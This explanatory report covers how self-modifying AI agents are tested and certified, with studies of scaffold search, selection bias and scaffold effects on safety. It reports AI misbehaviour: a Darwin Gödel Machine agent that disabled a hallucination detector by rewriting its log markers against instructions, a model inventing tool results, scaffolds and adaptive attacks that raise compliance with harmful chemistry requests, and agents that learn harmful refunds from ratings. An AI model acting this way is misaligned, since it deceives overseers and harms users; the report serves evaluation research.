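# Evaluating and certifying AI agents whose code changes after deployment

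## How an agent's code can change before and after release

An AI agent is a language model together with the software that lets it use tools and carry out tasks over many steps. A coding agent reads a bug report, searches the code base, edits files and runs the tests. A customer-support agent looks up an order and issues a refund. Before release, developers run an agent on a set of test tasks and measure how often it succeeds and how often it does something it shouldn't. An assessor may then certify that a particular version met particular requirements under particular conditions. Testing and certification rest on the assumption that customers will use the tested version. Some agents break this assumption by rewriting their own prompts, tools and program code while in use.

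The language model usually stays the same through all this. Its behaviour comes from its weights, the numbers that training sets, and changing those takes more training. The scaffold, meaning everything in the agent except the weights, is ordinary text and code, which an agent can edit much as it edits any other file. (Many papers call the scaffold a "harness".)

### What a test result describes

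*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) divides the scaffold into prompts, memory, tools and control logic. Prompts are the standing instructions. Memory includes the stored material and the rules for storing and retrieving it. Tools are programs the model can call, such as a search function or a payment interface. Control logic is the code that routes requests, schedules work and enforces limits.

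*MedicalHarness* (2026), a comparison of scaffolds on medical tasks, defines the scaffold as the part of an agent that, at each turn, selects what the model sees, carries out the model's reply, and determines whether to stop. The model responds only to the text the scaffold gives it, and it can't pay a refund or delete a file unless the scaffold carries out the request. On this definition, an agent is one model paired with one scaffold, and a test score measures the two together.

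The scaffold can greatly affect an agent's score. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar turn-based games that come without instructions. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from September 2026, OpenAI's model scored 62.7% at its highest reasoning setting in a standard scaffold, where it carries forward whatever notes it chooses to keep. At the same setting, it scored 98.6% in a scaffold that preserves its hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. At the low setting, the gap was wider, with scores of 17.5% and 98.0%. The model was not retrained between these runs, so a tester who saw only the 17.5% score would have badly underrated what it could do in other software.

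*Finding the Right Fit* (2026) reports similar results from a broader but less controlled comparison. Across 66 model-scaffold pairings on three sets of tasks, the ranking of the models changed with the task set, and so did the best scaffold for each model. The comparison used one counted run per task and didn't fully match settings or budgets, so the differences can't be attributed to any one component.

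A test result can depend on more than the model and its scaffold. When *MedicalHarness* swaps scaffolds, it holds fixed the tasks and their environments, the exact model checkpoint, the software that serves the model, the amount of text the model can take in, the time limit and the random seeds. A result therefore strictly applies only to the tested model in the tested scaffold, on those tasks and under those running conditions. Most departures from those conditions probably do little harm, but we can't tell from the score alone which ones are harmless.

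### Search that stops and modification that doesn't

Automated changes to a scaffold can happen entirely before release. In an offline search, a program generates many agent designs, scores them on test tasks and selects one. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, a well-known example, a coding agent rewrites its own code and each version is scored on a benchmark. The search may produce many versions, some of them strange, but customers receive only the selected one. *Live-SWE-agent* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the result as a static agent, meaning that the same program is used for every later problem.

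Live self-modification means that a deployed agent changes its own scaffold and the changes persist into later tasks. *Self-Evolving Agent Harness* (Wei, Guan and colleagues, 2026) gives two requirements. First, the system must use feedback from its own runs to construct or select revisions, and must keep the mechanism for making further revisions. Second, it must store the accepted revisions and load them in a later run.

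These requirements concern the deployment, so the search algorithm used to develop an agent doesn't determine whether they apply. A company could run a self-rewriting search and release the winning agent without the search code, in which case the product is an ordinary fixed program. If the company also ships the search code, the released agent is only the latest version, and more can follow. An agent that proposes edits to its own code is still modifying itself in deployment, even if a person must accept each edit.

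Changes to an agent's memory are harder to classify. Wei and colleagues count an agent as revising its scaffold if it learns a reusable procedure or changes its rules for what to remember, but not if it just appends to a log or shortens its conversation history under fixed rules. For example, a support agent that stores a customer's address is keeping records, but one that stores "customers who mention a lawyer get a refund at once" has acquired a new policy, even though both entries may be in the same file.

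### Edits that last for one task

Live-SWE-agent, a system built by Xia and colleagues, shows why persistence matters for testing. It starts each software problem with a scaffold of about 100 lines and access to the command line. After every step, a short message prompts the model to consider whether a new tool would help. If so, the model writes a script and runs it like any other command. One script edits files and prints a warning if the text it should replace is missing. The standard command `sed` reports success in that case, so an agent may continue as though it had made the edit. Another script prints library catalogue records in readable form, which is of little use outside that project.

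On 50 problems, the agent using Claude 4.5 Sonnet wrote 3.28 tools on average and solved 76% of the problems, compared with 62% without tool-making. With GPT-5-Nano, a much weaker model, tool-making reduced the solve rate from 44% to 14% because the model often got stuck in a loop.

Live-SWE-agent discards the tools it writes after each problem, which makes it easier to test than its name suggests. It started all 500 problems in the benchmark SWE-bench Verified from the same program and wrote its tools during the test. Its score of 75.4% with Claude 4.5 Sonnet therefore already reflects the good and bad tools it tends to write, and it starts a later user's problem from that same program. Xia and colleagues propose saving useful tools for future tasks as a next step. This would be live self-modification, because the code the agent starts with would change as it saved tools.

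Operators have an incentive to let an agent's edits accumulate, because code written for one task can save work on later ones. Wei and colleagues relay a demonstration in which the coding agent Codex, with a plugin that retains the tools it generates, worked through office spreadsheets from different regions of a company. On the first task, making the tools cut the number of tool calls from 13 to 3 but used 15.7% more tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes) and 54.9% more time. From the second task on, the savings from reusing the tools outweighed the extra tokens used to make them, and after five tasks the cumulative saving was 110,351 tokens. The demonstration's two sets of figures disagree about how much extra the first task used, and nobody has repeated the runs, so the exact numbers deserve little weight. The general pattern of extra work on the first task and savings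 on every later one is what one would expect.

### Edits to text and edits to code

Persistent edits can change different parts of an agent. Hermes Agent, an assistant that anyone can install on a rented server and message through Telegram, works largely through skills, which are reusable procedures that the agent writes down and consults later. It creates these skills from experience and improves them during use, according to Nous Research's *Hermes Agent*. Editing a skill file or a prompt changes the agent's behaviour only by changing what the model reads, so the edit works only to the extent that the model follows the new text.

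Unlike an edit to a skill file, an edit to program code works whether or not the model complies. Suppose an agent keeps bundling several database lookups into one command and then mixes up the answers. The model would mostly follow a new instruction in a skill file to make the lookups one at a time, though perhaps less reliably late in a long conversation. A new check in the code could block bundled lookups every time. Code edits can also change things that no skill file controls, such as the order in which checks run or which component receives a message.

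Wei and colleagues distinguish text edits from executable revisions by the role of the edited part, not its file format. They group a script that only rearranges calls to existing tools with the text edits, but count rewriting a tool, or the mechanism that dispatches calls to it, as an executable revision.

Text edits carry risks too. They are easier to read than code edits, but a reader can't work out how a sentence will affect a language model the way a programmer can often work out what a condition in code will do. Text edits also accumulate. Wei and colleagues warn that temporary workarounds can become standing rules, and that an instruction an attacker has slipped into one task can persist into later ones.

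### One cycle of MOSS

MOSS, a system from May 2026, makes persistent edits to program code. Its developers applied it to OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that people use through services such as WhatsApp and Slack.

MOSS begins each cycle by scanning the agent's past sessions for tasks that went wrong and gathering them into a batch with the original transcripts. Before changing any code, it chooses four to seven criteria for judging each task, rates the old transcripts on a four-level scale from "missing" to "strong", and locks the criteria so that later steps can't replace them with easier ones.

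MOSS then calls an external coding agent once per stage, in a fixed order. The coding agent reads the transcripts and writes a diagnosis without proposing a fix. Next it writes a plan that names the files to change, and reviews that plan. It then makes the edit as a single recorded change to the code and reviews the result against the plan. The same kind of tool does the writing and the reviewing, but in separate calls. If a review ends in rejection, the work goes back for another round, up to a limit.

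Reading code doesn't reveal every fault, so MOSS also runs it. It builds a candidate, which is the agent with the edit applied, and starts several short-lived containers from it. Each container is an isolated package of the candidate and everything it needs to run. In each one, the candidate attempts the tasks from the batch several times, to expose erratic behaviour, without access to the live agent's network or files. The coding agent rates the new transcripts on the locked points and decides whether the batch is fixed, the edit needs more work, the model itself isn't good enough, or no change within the present scaffold would help.

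If the batch is fixed, the agent notifies the user, who has to give a command before the new version goes live. A supervisor program on the host machine then restarts the agent from the candidate's container image, leaving the user's sessions, memory and passwords in place. Over the next 90 seconds, the supervisor runs health checks every five seconds. If three in a row pass, it keeps the new version; otherwise it rolls back to the last version known to work. The checks cover a recent heartbeat signal, a running container and two status commands, so they catch an agent that has crashed but not one that runs smoothly and gives wrong answers.

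For the published trial, the developers supplied the batch instead of collecting it from users. It held two benchmark tasks, each in a Chinese and an English version, for four in total. One task was to check which urgent support tickets had breached their response-time rules, and the other was to trace which restocking jobs were failing and why. OpenClaw, running on the model DeepSeek V3.2, gave incomplete answers. The diagnosis was that the scaffold handled some tool results badly, especially when the agent bundled lookups into one command and got merged output back. The edit added 177 lines and removed one, across three files. It attached a usage hint to results that described several items at once, and it blocked the bundled commands. An outside grader scored the agent from 0 to 1 before and after the edit, averaging three runs per task.

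| Task | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Ticket check, Chinese | 0.33 | 0.53 |
| Ticket check, English | 0.25 | 0.55 |
| Restocking trace, Chinese | 0.22 | 0.46 |
| Restocking trace, English | 0.21 | 0.90 |
| Mean | 0.25 | 0.61 |

This is a substantial gain from one cycle with the model unchanged, but it is uneven. Only the English restocking task reached the benchmark's pass mark of 0.75 on average. The same task in Chinese ended at about half the English score, though some of that gap may be noise because each task had three trials.

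The more serious limit is that the same four tasks were both the input to the cycle and the test of its result. The trial therefore shows that MOSS can repair failures it is given, but it didn't test anything else OpenClaw does, including jobs that had worked with bundled commands. The replay in containers is an admission gate, an automatic check that a candidate must pass before its edit takes effect, but it covers only the tasks that had already failed. The trial also approved the swap automatically, so it didn't test whether asking for a user's consent would prevent a bad swap. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, September 2026), from the group behind MOSS, points out that even with user approval and rollback, the adopted agent may do better on the tasks it used to fail and worse on the ones it used to handle.

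### A support agent that edits itself

In a made-up example, a shop's customer-support agent handles 1,000 requests a day and has a tool that pays refunds. Before release, it passed 380 of 400 test tasks (95%). After release, it works roughly as MOSS does and makes ten persistent edits a week, some to its skill files and some to its code.

If the suite is a fair sample of real requests, a 95% pass rate means about 50 failures a day. With 400 tasks, the usual margin of error is about two percentage points either way, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 30 to 70 failures a day. The edits are based on those failures.

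In Cai and colleagues' notation, the released agent is $A_0$, the agent after one edit is $A_1$, and so on. At ten evenly spaced edits a week, a new version arrives every 700 requests, or about every 17 hours, so the version the company tested is replaced within a day. Customers are dealing with $A_{10}$ by the end of the week and $A_{520}$ after a year.

The later versions may well be better, but they may also be worse in ways the pass rate doesn't show. An edit that fixed five of the 20 failing test tasks and broke five of the 380 passing ones would leave the pass rate at 95%, and one of the new failures might be a refund to the wrong person. The company still quotes the 95% from before release, which describes only the version tested then.

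## Testing the one fixed agent that an offline search produces

The shop's test result went out of date because its support agent kept changing. If the shop instead ran an offline search, stopped it, and released the winning agent without the ability to edit itself, customers would use the same program the shop had tested.

Test results also accumulate when the program is fixed. Suppose the shop mostly fears refunds to the wrong person, and 400 test tasks produce none. By a standard rule of thumb (three divided by the number of trials), the true rate could still be as high as 0.75%, or seven or eight wrong refunds a day. If the shop keeps testing and reaches 3,000 tasks without a wrong refund, that limit falls to 0.1%, or one a day. It could run the same 3,000 tasks on a snapshot of the self-editing agent, but it would then have to argue that the results apply to later versions.

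An offline search does create a testing problem of its own, which is that the score that wins the search is usually too high.

### How the Darwin Gödel Machine searched

The original Gödel machine was a theoretical design for a program that rewrites itself only when it can prove that the rewrite will help. Such proofs are out of reach in practice, so Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced them with scores on coding benchmarks. Their search started from one simple agent, which could run shell commands and view or overwrite whole files, and built up an archive of its descendants. Each iteration had four steps:

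1. The search program picks a parent from the archive at random, favouring agents that score well and have few working children.
2. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the log of a task that the parent failed and proposes one general improvement.
3. The parent writes that improvement into a copy of its own code, which becomes the child.
4. The child takes benchmark tests. It joins the archive if it runs and can still edit a code base, even if it scores worse than its parent. About half of the agents in the main run met this condition.

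For an agent with score $\alpha$ and $n$ working children, the weight in the random draw is

$$w = \frac{1}{1+e^{-10(\alpha-0.5)}}\cdot\frac{1}{1+n}.$$

An agent that solves 50% of its tasks and has four children gets a weight of 0.1. One that solves 20% and has no children gets 0.047, so the search still picks it about half as often. Keeping weak agents available for selection seems to have helped. The full method reached 50.0% on SWE-bench, compared with 39.7% for a version that always picked the top scorer and 23.0% for one that always built on the latest agent.

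Testing was expensive, so the search did it in stages. Each new agent took 10 SWE-bench tasks, and those that could still edit code took 50 more. An agent that solved over 40% of these 60 tasks and ranked in the archive's top two took another 140, for a total of 200. After 80 iterations, the best agent solved 50.0%, up from 20.0% for the starting agent, with the same underlying model (Claude 3.5 Sonnet). The run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000. The winning changes were fairly mundane, including an editing tool that could replace a single string instead of a whole file, and a workflow that made several attempts at a problem and had a model choose the best one.

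The score is now of historical interest, since Live-SWE-agent later reached 75.4% on the full benchmark with a newer model. These agents edited their own code but never did so in live use, which is the important point for testing. The researchers ran them in isolated sandboxes with time limits and limited network access, and did not deploy them in real development work. The agents also couldn't change the code that managed the archive.

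Later searches let agents change more of themselves. The Decoder's *Meta's hyperagents improve at tasks and improve at improving* describes a successor in which agents also rewrite the component that proposes improvements. The researchers ran those experiments in sandboxes too, and reported performance on separate test tasks.

### Why the winner's score is too high

Suppose a search produces 80 agents, each with a true pass rate of 50%, and tests each one on 200 tasks. If every result is like a coin flip, an agent's score varies around 50% with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.5 \times 0.5/200}$, or about 3.5 percentage points. The search picks the agent with the highest score, which here is just the luckiest one. The largest of 80 draws from a normal distribution is on average about 2.43 standard deviations above the mean, or about 8.6 points in this case. The chosen agent would therefore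 score about 58.6% on average, even though its true pass rate is 50% and every test was fair.

Real agents do differ in quality, which makes the bias smaller. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, model this case. Let $s$ be the standard deviation of the candidates' true pass rates, $e$ the standard deviation of the measurement error that differs between candidates, and $\kappa_K$ the expected maximum of $K$ standard normal draws. The winner's advantage over the average candidate is then overstated by

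$$\frac{e^2}{\sqrt{s^2+e^2}}\,\kappa_K.$$

With $s=0$ this gives the 8.6 points above. If the true pass rates of the 80 agents vary with a standard deviation of 5 points, the overstatement falls to about 5 points, and the winner's true pass rate is about 10 points above the average agent's. Selection finds a better agent in this example, but the winning score overstates how much better it is. Agents from one search tend to pass and fail the same tasks, so $e$ is probably smaller than the coin-flip figure.

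Most of the Darwin Gödel Machine's gain on SWE-bench can't be due to luck. If all 80 agents had been only as good as the starting agent, the best score on 200 tasks would have been around 27%, far below the selected agent's 50.0%. But that agent was selected for its score, so 50.0% probably overstates its ability somewhat.

The same team's results on Polyglot, a benchmark of coding exercises in several languages, show the overstatement. The winner solved 38.0% of the 50 tasks used in the search but only 30.7% of the full benchmark. The starting agent, which no search had selected, scored 14.0% on the search tasks and 14.2% on the full benchmark, so the measured gain shrank from 24.0 points to 16.5. The full benchmark includes the search tasks, so the winner's score on new tasks must be slightly below 30.7%. Repeating the search doesn't correct the overstatement. Three Polyglot runs averaged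 40.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, but if each run's score is the best from its search, the scores can agree closely and all be too high.

The bias gets much worse with small test sets. Hu and Tang had small Qwen models repeatedly rewrite their own instructions, keep a rewrite if it scored better, and then take a separate test of 600 items. With 16 items for selection, the loop's final score was 13 to 20 points above the separate test score, and with 256 items it was 1 to 5 points above. An existing prompt optimizer, GEPA, did no better with 16 items, and in one setting it showed a gain of 6.2 points for a program that was actually 0.9 points worse. These experiments changed only instructions, on classification and maths questions, so I wouldn't apply the exact figures to agents that edit code.

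### Testing on tasks the search never used

The remedy is to freeze the winner and then run it on fresh tasks. In the coin-flip example, the winner would average 50% on 200 new tasks, because luck on the old tasks doesn't carry over, though a single run could easily score 46% or 54%. When Hu and Tang scored the starting and final instructions on 64 fresh items, the average bias disappeared and the typical error in the reported gain fell from 15.5 points to 5.7. That error was still about as large as a typical gain, and they estimate that detecting a gain of a few points would take a few hundred items.

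A few hundred fresh tasks are cheap next to the search. In the Darwin Gödel Machine run, 60 SWE-bench tasks cost about $350. The benchmark has 500 problems, which leaves 300 that the search never touched, and running one agent on all of them would cost about $1,750 at that rate, or 8% of the cost of the search. (Better agents tended to cost more to run, so the real figure could be higher.)

If the shop tests five finalists on fresh tasks and releases the best, the winner's score is again too high, because the same tasks were used to choose it. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, propose a way to get more out of a limited set of tasks. They freeze the finalists and split the tasks into two parts, using one part to weight the finalists and the other to score them, then repeat this with many different splits and average the results. Within each split, no task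 is used for both weighting and scoring, which removes the inflation. However, the method spreads its weight over several finalists, so the result describes a mixture of them. To certify one named program, the shop still needs tasks that played no part in choosing it.

Some searches show no gain on this kind of test. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang, Zhu et al., 2026) divided a benchmark of 89 command-line tasks into 45 for the search, 10 for choosing the winner and 34 for the final test. Averaged over three models, the winning scaffolds solved 63.2% of the final tasks, the same as the starting scaffold. A test of 34 tasks could miss a real gain of a few points, but probably not a large one.

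Wang and colleagues also checked whether extra attempts could explain gains that people credit to better scaffolds. On all 89 tasks, with no access to the grading tests, the starting scaffold averaged 68.2%. Letting the model answer five times and choose the best one raised the average to 72.3%, while a search with a similar budget reached 67.4%. The Darwin Gödel Machine's winning agent also makes several attempts per problem, so some of its advantage over the starting agent may come from them.

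Wang and colleagues found large gains on long games. On ARC-AGI-3, letting the agent revise its scaffold raised Claude Opus 4.8's average score from 43.3 to 77.5. But each scaffold adapted to the game it was scored on, so these scores don't measure how a single frozen agent would do on new games.

The Darwin Gödel Machine's winners have a better record. The researchers moved them, unchanged, to other benchmarks and other models:

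| Search that produced the agent | Tested on | Model | Starting agent | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | Polyglot | o3-mini | 14.2% | 28.9% |
| Polyglot | SWE-bench | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20.0% | 24.5% |
| SWE-bench | SWE-bench | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| SWE-bench | SWE-bench | o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| Polyglot | Polyglot | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.0% | 33.3% |
| Polyglot | Polyglot | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6% | 36.8% |

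The cleanest evidence of generalization comes from testing agents across benchmarks, because neither search had used the other's tasks. The best agent from the SWE-bench search did nearly as well on Polyglot as the best agent from the Polyglot search. Zhang, Hu and colleagues also conclude that the improvements generalize across models. The SWE-bench results support this, but the Polyglot results barely do, since a gain of 16.5 points with o3-mini shrank to little more than one point with either Claude model. Much of what the Polyglot search found may have been ways around weaknesses specific to o3-mini.

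### An agent that defeated the measure

Testing on fresh tasks corrects for luck, but it doesn't help if the measure is flawed. An appendix to the Darwin Gödel Machine paper reports such a case.

The researchers ran a separate search to fix a fault in Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In long conversations, the model sometimes wrote out a tool call and an invented result as ordinary text, for example reporting that all tests had passed when it hadn't run any. To detect this, the agent's code added markers to the log whenever the model used a tool. If the markers appeared in the model's own text, the model must have been imitating a tool call. Each agent attempted three SWE-bench tasks and got a score from 0 to 2, where 2 meant that it used tools in every model call and never invented a result.

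In a run of 150 iterations, one agent reached a perfect score of 2.0 after two modifications. It had replaced the markers in the log with a more structured format, despite an instruction not to change them, so the detector had nothing to find and the underlying fault remained. The edit looks like ordinary tidying, but the search still rewarded it. The second-best agent scored 1.67 without disabling the detector, partly by deleting invented tool calls from the model's text. Releasing the top scorer would therefore have been a mistake, and testing it on new tasks with the same detector would have given it a top score again.

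The researchers had hidden the detector's code from the agents, and found that agents defeated the measure more often when they could see the code. But the detector relied on markers produced by code that the agents could edit. Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Harnesses That Improve Themselves*, recommend keeping graders, tests and logs in read-only storage outside the agent's sandbox. Here, the sandbox's own software could have recorded the tool calls. Freezing the agent also helps, because a person can read through the winner's changes once, without keeping up with new ones.

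The main SWE-bench search carried a similar risk. The model that diagnosed failures had access to the private tests used for grading, so it could have passed on fixes for specific problems. The researchers inspected the logs and code changes and found no sign of this. The Polyglot result is more reassuring, since memorized SWE-bench fixes would not help there.

### Old scores in an archive

A developer may return to an archive months later to restart the search or to release a different agent. The stored scores will reflect the tests and rules that applied when they were recorded.

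In *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when the rules change partway through a search. They had language models rewrite programs that check permissions before acting, to make them more efficient. One optimization was to reuse the result of an earlier permission check until the version number on the user's access token changed. Programs that did this passed every test. The researchers then introduced delegated permissions, which someone further up the chain could revoke without changing the version number. The optimized programs kept acting on revoked permissions.

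The experiment covered 48 searches, half of which used the Darwin Gödel Machine's own code for choosing parents and updating the archive. When programs were selected by their stored scores, 22 of the 48 searches still selected an unsafe program after 100 iterations, although each of those archives also contained a correct one. In a matched comparison at 60 iterations, refreshing the scores left no selected programs that were unsafe on the updated tests and three that were unsafe on independently written tests. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote the edits in all 22 failed searches, and the searches that used Claude Sonnet 4.5 had no failures, so the failure rate would probably be quite different with other models or tasks.

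### What sign-off covers

A frozen agent can become unsafe without any change to its code. In a related experiment, Zhang, Wang and colleagues ran 72 searches, took the latest program from each that had passed all the old tests, and ran it under new permission rules. Of these 72 programs, 37 were still fully correct, 20 were unsafe and 15 failed in other ways. The simple programs that the searches started from, which looked up the current permission on every request, all stayed correct.

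Sign-off on a frozen agent therefore covers one program, running with a particular model and tools, on the kind of tasks that the test sample represents, under the rules that the tests encode. Within those limits, a score on fresh tasks is a sound estimate with a known margin of error. The estimate may no longer hold if the shop starts selling subscriptions, because customers will make requests that the sample didn't contain. Changes to the tools matter too. If the payment service starts reporting amounts in cents instead of dollars, the agent may refund a hundred times too much.

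Changing the model can matter as much, even when the new model is stronger. Shah and Kathrotia took two scaffolds that a search had developed around Gemini 3.8 Flash and ran them, without changing them, on the stronger Gemini 4 Argon. On held-out tasks, one scaffold's score fell from 42.5% to 30.0% and the other's from 40.0% to 37.5%. The larger drop is only five of 40 tasks, so it could partly be chance. Still, a company that rents its model from a provider can't assume that its test results will hold after an upgrade, and it may not control when the upgrade happens.

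Freezing the agent also preserves its known faults. The shop's agent would keep failing about 50 customers a day until the next release. The shop can run another search to fix those failures, but that search will produce a new program, and testing it properly will require tasks that neither search has used.

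## How far a changed scaffold alters measured safety

The ARC-AGI-3 scores showed that a new scaffold can greatly change how many tasks a model completes. In experiments that kept the model fixed, changing the scaffold shifted measured safety by anywhere from less than one percentage point to 70. If a model kept refusing harmful requests or resisting a user's pressure to agree in any scaffold, a self-modifying agent's old safety results would stay informative for a long time.

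### Six models in four configurations

One large experiment comes from a researcher with a background in medicine, who described it in February 2026 in *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding* and later corrected several of the figures. The researcher pre-registered the experiment, which means publishing the hypotheses and the planned analysis before collecting data. (One of the six models joined afterwards.)

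Each model answered the same questions in four configurations. In the direct configuration, it receives the question and answers it. ReAct, a common agent design, lets the model alternate between reasoning and tool calls for up to five rounds. In the multi-agent configuration, a second copy of the model criticizes the first copy's draft, and the first copy may then revise it once. Map-reduce splits a question into sub-questions, gives each one to a separate worker, and combines the workers' answers.

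The 2,617 questions came from four benchmarks. TruthfulQA covers common misconceptions, and BBQ covers social stereotypes. The third measures sycophancy, the tendency to agree with whatever opinion the user holds. The fourth checks whether a model refuses harmful requests without also refusing harmless ones. The questions produced 62,808 answers, of which 60,112 remained after some were excluded, for example because they were empty.

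Models gave the safe or correct answer 75.9% of the time in the direct configuration. The rate was less than 1 point lower with ReAct (75.1%) and the critic (75.0%), and 7.3 points lower with map-reduce (68.6%).

### Showing that two versions are equivalent

When a test finds no statistically significant difference between two versions, the versions may be alike, or the test may be too small to detect a difference. Suppose the shop's support agent passes 95% of 400 tasks before an edit and 93% of 400 fresh tasks after it. The drop isn't significant, but the 90% confidence interval for the change is −4.8 to +0.8 points, so the edit could have nearly doubled the failure rate.

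An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof, so the tester has to show that the versions are close rather than that they differ. The tester first chooses a margin, two points in this experiment, and then tests two hypotheses: that the new version is at least two points worse, and that it is at least two points better. If the tester can reject both, the versions count as equivalent. With the usual 5% threshold for each hypothesis, this means the whole 90% confidence interval must lie between −2 and +2.

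ReAct and the critic both passed, with intervals of −1.2 to −0.3 and −1.4 to −0.3, but map-reduce was far outside the margin. The drops for ReAct and the critic are smaller than the margin but probably real. Both were statistically significant, because about 15,000 answers per configuration are enough to detect a change of 0.8 points.

The tester has to fix the margin in advance, since otherwise almost any result can pass with a wide enough one. It is also a judgement about what matters. For the shop, two points would mean 20 more failures a day. And equivalence is expensive to show. If an edit truly changes nothing, the shop would need about 2,000 tasks on each version for an 80% chance of passing a two-point test. At ten edits a week that is 20,000 test runs, almost three times the number of requests the agent handles. (Running the same tasks on both versions would reduce this, because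 many of the results would match.)

### Differences between models

The averages don't show the large differences between models. The table gives each model's safe-answer rate in the direct configuration and how many points it changes with each scaffold. Gemini's figures leave out sycophancy because the provider served a different model for those questions.

| Model | Direct | ReAct | Critic | Map-reduce |
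|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 85.2% | −2.0 | −1.3 | −15.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 70.2% | +1.0 | +0.6 | −15.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 73.4% | −0.8 | −3.9 | −6.9 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 72.9% | −2.8 | −3.9 | −6.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 89.6% | −2.3 | −0.2 | +0.8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 67.0% | +2.4 | +3.8 | +0.9 |

The same scaffold change can raise one model's score on a benchmark and lower another's. Under map-reduce, the average rate of resisting sycophancy barely changed across all models, but Claude Opus 4.6 resisted it 16.8 points less often than before and Llama 4 resisted it 18.8 points more often.

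The critic's small average effect also hides a gain on some BBQ questions and a larger loss on others. Some BBQ passages contain the answer to their question. For the rest, the correct response is that the answer can't be determined. With the critic, accuracy rose from 96.8% to 98.6% on the unanswerable questions but fell from 84.9% to 67.9% on the answerable ones. A developer who relied on the overall figure would have wrongly concluded that the critic was harmless for a product that has to answer questions like these. Only four of the 12 combinations of scaffold and benchmark passed the equivalence test.

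### How much of the map-reduce loss came from the question format

Three of the four benchmarks are multiple choice, but map-reduce tended to drop the answer options, so the workers were answering a different kind of question. The researcher logged 150 questions as they passed through the scaffold. Half arrived with answer options, but only 8 of the 423 prompts that reached workers contained any.

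To measure how much this mattered, the researcher added the options back to every worker's prompt and reran 200 questions from TruthfulQA and BBQ on five models. Out of 1,000 answers per configuration, 854 were safe in the direct configuration, 681 with ordinary map-reduce and 784 with the options restored. Restoring the options recovered about 60% of the loss. The share ranged from 40% for GPT-5.2 to 91% for Claude Opus 4.6, except for Llama 4, where it was zero.

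The corrected analysis doesn't support the February post's conclusion that all of the scaffold effect came from format. Part of the loss remained with the restored prompts, and the recovered part may not be entirely due to format, because those prompts also contained an instruction to consider the options.

The 7.3-point loss probably wouldn't carry over to a support agent, because customers who ask a shop for a refund don't supply a list of possible answers. But if an edit made the agent delegate part of each request without including the line that says who may receive a refund, the agent would get worse for much the same reason.

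Answer format also affects safety scores, even when the scaffold stays the same. When five models answered the same sycophancy questions in their own words instead of choosing an option, the rate of safe answers rose from 33.7% to 53.3%. Scoring differed between the two formats, so some of the gap may come from the graders. An edit that only changes how an agent phrases its answers could therefore shift its safety score without changing its conduct.

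### A change of wording alone

A further test varied the scaffold's instructions but kept its structure fixed, with the same four calls to the model. Neutral wording changed accuracy on 300 BBQ questions by less than four points for each of the six models. Telling the models to review their answers rigorously for bias lowered accuracy for all six, by 2.3 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and by 22.0 for Mistral Large 2. The models had become too cautious, and said the question couldn't be answered even when the passage contained the answer. Equally insistent wording about misconceptions raised TruthfulQA scores for all six, by up to 18.7 points.

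A few sentences of instruction changed some models' results more than adding a second agent did. These comparisons were not formally tested, unlike those in the main experiment, but a fall of 22 points on 300 questions is too large to be noise.

The scaffolds in this experiment were simple. ReAct had a calculator, a notepad and a text search over the question itself, and the model called a tool in only about a quarter of the ReAct answers. The questions measure only what a model says, although an agent can also do harm by acting. Changing the scaffold can have much larger effects in working agents, which have longer instructions and more powerful tools.

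### Harmful requests to scientific agents

Lee, Sriram and Erichson (2026), in *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?*, compared four bare models with the same models inside five existing scaffolds for scientific work. They sent each of 50 undisguised harmful chemistry requests three times and counted a request as successful if at least one reply gave harmful help. GPT-5.5 judged all the replies, including its own.

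GPT-5.2 on its own complied with one of the 50 requests (2%). With the wording unchanged, it complied with 2% inside the scaffold STELLA, 4% inside CACTUS, 20% inside ChemToolAgent, 24% inside Biomni and 72% inside DrugAgent.

On plain requests, newer models shifted less. DrugAgent added 46 points for GPT-5.5, 18 for GPT-5.6-Luna and nothing for GPT-6-Luna. But when Lee and colleagues used an attack that adapts to the model's replies, it succeeded on 2% of requests against GPT-6-Luna alone and on 8% to 30% when the model ran inside one of the five scaffolds.

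These results don't show which part of a scaffold was responsible, so a developer can't use them to decide which edits to avoid. In tests of coding agents, *V³AST-Bench* (2026) found that the choice of scaffold affected the safety of stronger models more than that of weaker ones. *HarnessRisk* (2026), which ran 14 pairings of model and scaffold through 128 workflows, found that the safety ranking of models can change substantially from one scaffold to another.

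### Changes that agents make themselves

People wrote the scaffolds in all these comparisons. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, studied agents that change themselves and looked for unintended harm from changes to the model, memory, tools and workflow. The model changes through further training, which alters its weights rather than the scaffold. Safety fell after this training too, and a round of corrective training restored only part of it.

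Shao and colleagues had a coding agent work on ordinary software bugs for three rounds and save strategies from its attempts to memory. They then asked it to write harmful code. It refused 99.4% of the requests without the strategies in its context and 54.4% with them.

In a second experiment, models received a record of past cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, along with the ratings that followed. Several leading models picked whatever had earned high ratings before in more than 60% of cases, even when it hurt the customer or the business. No model did so without the record.

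One variant is especially relevant to the shop. A simulated service agent handled 100 rounds of requests and took a ten-question safety test every ten rounds. Its results were stable until round 60 and then collapsed. In the rounds before the collapse, it had granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and concluded that refunds lead to high ratings. This was a single run with a small test, but a monthly average would have given poor warning of such a change.

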